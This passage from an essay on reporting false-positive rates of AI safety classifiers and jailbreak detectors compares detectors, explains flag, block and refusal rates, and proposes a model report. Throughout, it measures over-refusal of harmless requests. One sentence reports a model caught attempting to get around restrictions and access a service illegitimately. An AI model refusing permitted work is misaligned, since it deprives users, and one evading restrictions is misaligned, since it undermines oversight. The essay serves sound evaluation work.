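| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 13.0% | 10–17% | 1.6% | 41% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 2.9% | 1.4–5.4% | 1.1% | 13% |

Biswas set all four detectors to a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, so reporting only that rate would make them look equally good. On difficult prompts, ProtectAI's false-positive rate is about 16 times the judge's.

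Pooling the two sets wouldn't help. ProtectAI flagged about 160 of the 738 prompts across both sets, or 22%, but that figure reflects the sizes of the two datasets, not the mix of prompts in any product. With separate rates, readers can calculate the average for their own mix and see who is likely to get the false alarms.

A set that is difficult for one detector may be easier for another. The smaller Prompt Guard flagged 13.0% of NotInject but 19.6% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak dataset, which nobody had selected for difficulty. The judge flagged 2.9% and 8.8%, respectively. NotInject mainly tests whether a detector wrongly flags prompts because they contain certain words, so a detector that makes other kinds of mistakes needs to be tested on other difficult cases.

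Cunningham and colleagues also found that detectors with equal false-positive rates on ordinary traffic can differ in how often they flag benign scientific requests. They set the thresholds of a probe and two separate classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the better classifier, but it flagged more of the scientific requests. That difference could matter more to a biologist than the rate the three detectors share.

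### Flags, blocks and refusals

Developers often publish other rates that are easy to mistake for an FPR. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a detector flags, including real attacks. The block rate is the share that the system stops. The increase in refusals is how much the share of unanswered requests rises when the detector is added.

The flag rate and the block rate can differ greatly when a system has several stages. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for real use, a probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a second classifier, and the two together refused 0.05%. About 1 in 110 flagged cases ended in a refusal.

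OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stages that affect harmless users differently. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, so it is correct to flag a student's biology question at this stage. For some uses, another classifier can pause an answer that seems about to become harmful while a second check runs. If the check finds no harm, the answer continues after a short wait. A false positive at the last stage blocks the whole answer. A single false-positive rate for the entire system would not distinguish a pause from a block.

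Adding a classifier usually raises the refusal rate by less than the classifier's block rate, because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. If a classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the model would have refused 40% of those by itself, the refusal rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. This increase is a fair measure of the classifier's effect on users, but it understates how often the classifier blocks harmless requests.

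Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about an earlier version of its system, reports that the refusal rate on real traffic was "not statistically significantly higher" with the classifiers. The classifiers may still have increased refusals. Suppose a model refuses 1% of 5,000 conversations without a classifier and 1.38% of another 5,000 with it. The 95% interval for the increase runs from just below zero to 0.8 points, so the increase is not significant, but the classifier could be nearly doubling the refusal rate.

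### Production figures from developers

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is among the most informative figures a developer has published, because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured it in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores live traffic without affecting users. They call it both a flag rate and a refusal rate. It isn't an FPR, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, but it does limit the FPR. If *q* is the share of all queries that the system refuses and π is the base rate, the FPR can be at most

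*q*/(1 − π),

which is practically equal to *q* when attacks are rare. The system therefore wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million. The true FPR could be much lower if many of the refused queries were attacks. Sampling error is probably negligible in a month of traffic to a popular product. The limit is an average over all users, though, and doesn't show how often the system refuses a virologist.

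Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for their own version of the older design that Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for Sharma and colleagues' original system, which suggests a much larger, almost eightfold improvement. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantage over those two is that it uses far less compute.

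The paper also gives a target rate to compare with the realised rate. The researchers set the thresholds for the older design and one of the intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic, both below the target, whereas most detectors with thresholds set on curated instructions flagged more new traffic than intended.

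The paper mainly measures robustness by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts by hired attackers, rather than by a detection rate for each attack family. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The final system had one in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the earlier two-stage design's rate of 0.009, so the test doesn't establish which system is more robust.

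Other developers report their figures in different units. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared with 0.05% of queries without knowing how many queries a session contains. If each session contained 100 queries and errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 4.9% of sessions. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally strict, because the systems and their users differ. The headline also presents the trigger rate for all sessions as the rate of blocking a harmless greeting, which is a different and probably much smaller number.

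A rate per completion can understate how many tasks are affected, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 caught attempts to get around restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At 200 completions per task, 0.01% of completions could be spread across as many as 2% of tasks. Anthropic's figure also counts misbehaviour that the monitoring caught, so it is not a false-positive rate.

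A relative improvement is hard to use without the starting rate. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's claim that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than before. That could mean a drop from 10% of a customer's requests to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. He also gives rates for the FrontierBench benchmark, where triggering fell from 42% to 5%. Those figures are more useful because they include both rates, but they still don't separate correct flags from false ones.

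A false-positive rate may not count every harmless request that a classifier blocks. Anthropic defines false positives for Claude Fable 5.1 as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". It also chose a wide safety margin for this model, so the classifiers block some benign requests by design. Read literally, the definition excludes those requests, although the user gets no answer either way. A report should therefore state whether "harmless" means harmless in fact or permitted by the policy.

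Developers also measure how often the model itself refuses harmless requests, which can happen without any classifier. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports a rate of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5 on benign requests in sensitive areas, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI instead reports the share of benign biology prompts that the model did not refuse unnecessarily. This score fell from 0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.978 for Astra, which OpenAI calls a slight regression, but it means that the rate of unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The number of prompts matters here too, because a difference of this size could still be due to chance even with 1,000 prompts per model.

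The same card includes a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio counted both system blocks and answers that avoided the question as refusals, so this isn't the FPR of a classifier either. In OpenAI's broader safety evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. Whether Astra refuses more or fewer harmless requests than its predecessor therefore depends on which ones a customer sends.

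### A model report

This is what a full report could look like for the linear probe on Llama-3, using the results of Tehabsim and colleagues and the intervals calculated above:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Logistic regression on activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts |
| Unit | One user prompt |
| Threshold | 99th percentile of the scores on about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat |
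| Harmless test population | 500 other ToxicChat prompts, which real users sent to a chatbot |
| Target FPR | 1% |
| Realised FPR | 0.4% (2 of 500; 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%) |
| FPR on difficult harmless prompts | Not in the paper |
| Attacks | Published prompts from twelve families; the attackers did not adapt to the detector |
| Mean detection rate | 41.6%, with equal weight for each family |
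| Detection by family | SAA 0%; mean of the other eleven 45.4%; their separate rates are not in the paper |
| Expected flags per million prompts, 100 of them attacks | 42 true and 4,000 false (500 to 14,000); precision 1% (0.3% to 8%) |
| Expected flags per million prompts, 10,000 of them attacks | 4,160 true and 3,960 false (500 to 14,000); precision 51% (23% to 90%) |

The ranges in the last two rows reflect only the uncertainty in the FPR. They assume a fixed detection rate of 41.6%, though the actual rate would change with the mix of attacks. A potential buyer can use the two gaps to decide what to test first. A hospital, for example, would first want the FPR on questions about drugs and poisons.

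Developers have good reasons to publish something shorter. A table like this for every detector, model and setting would fill many pages, and few customers would read it. Detection rates by family also help attackers choose a technique. OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards out of the public card for that reason. A developer could publish the lowest family rate without naming the family, and give the full table to outside evaluators under an agreement. Information about harmless cases is much less useful to attackers, so secrecy is a weaker reason to leave it out.

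Most of the table fits into two sentences:

*At a threshold set for a 1% FPR on about 1,000 real chatbot messages, the probe flagged 2 of 500 others (0.4%; 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%). It caught 41.6% of published attack prompts on average over twelve families, and none from the worst family.*

Readers can use this to calculate the expected number of flags for whatever base rate they think likely. The short version is probably enough for a detector that only sends prompts to a second check. If a flag blocks an answer or suspends an account, the developer should add a third sentence giving the false-positive rate on difficult harmless prompts, because most of the false positives will affect the people who write those prompts.
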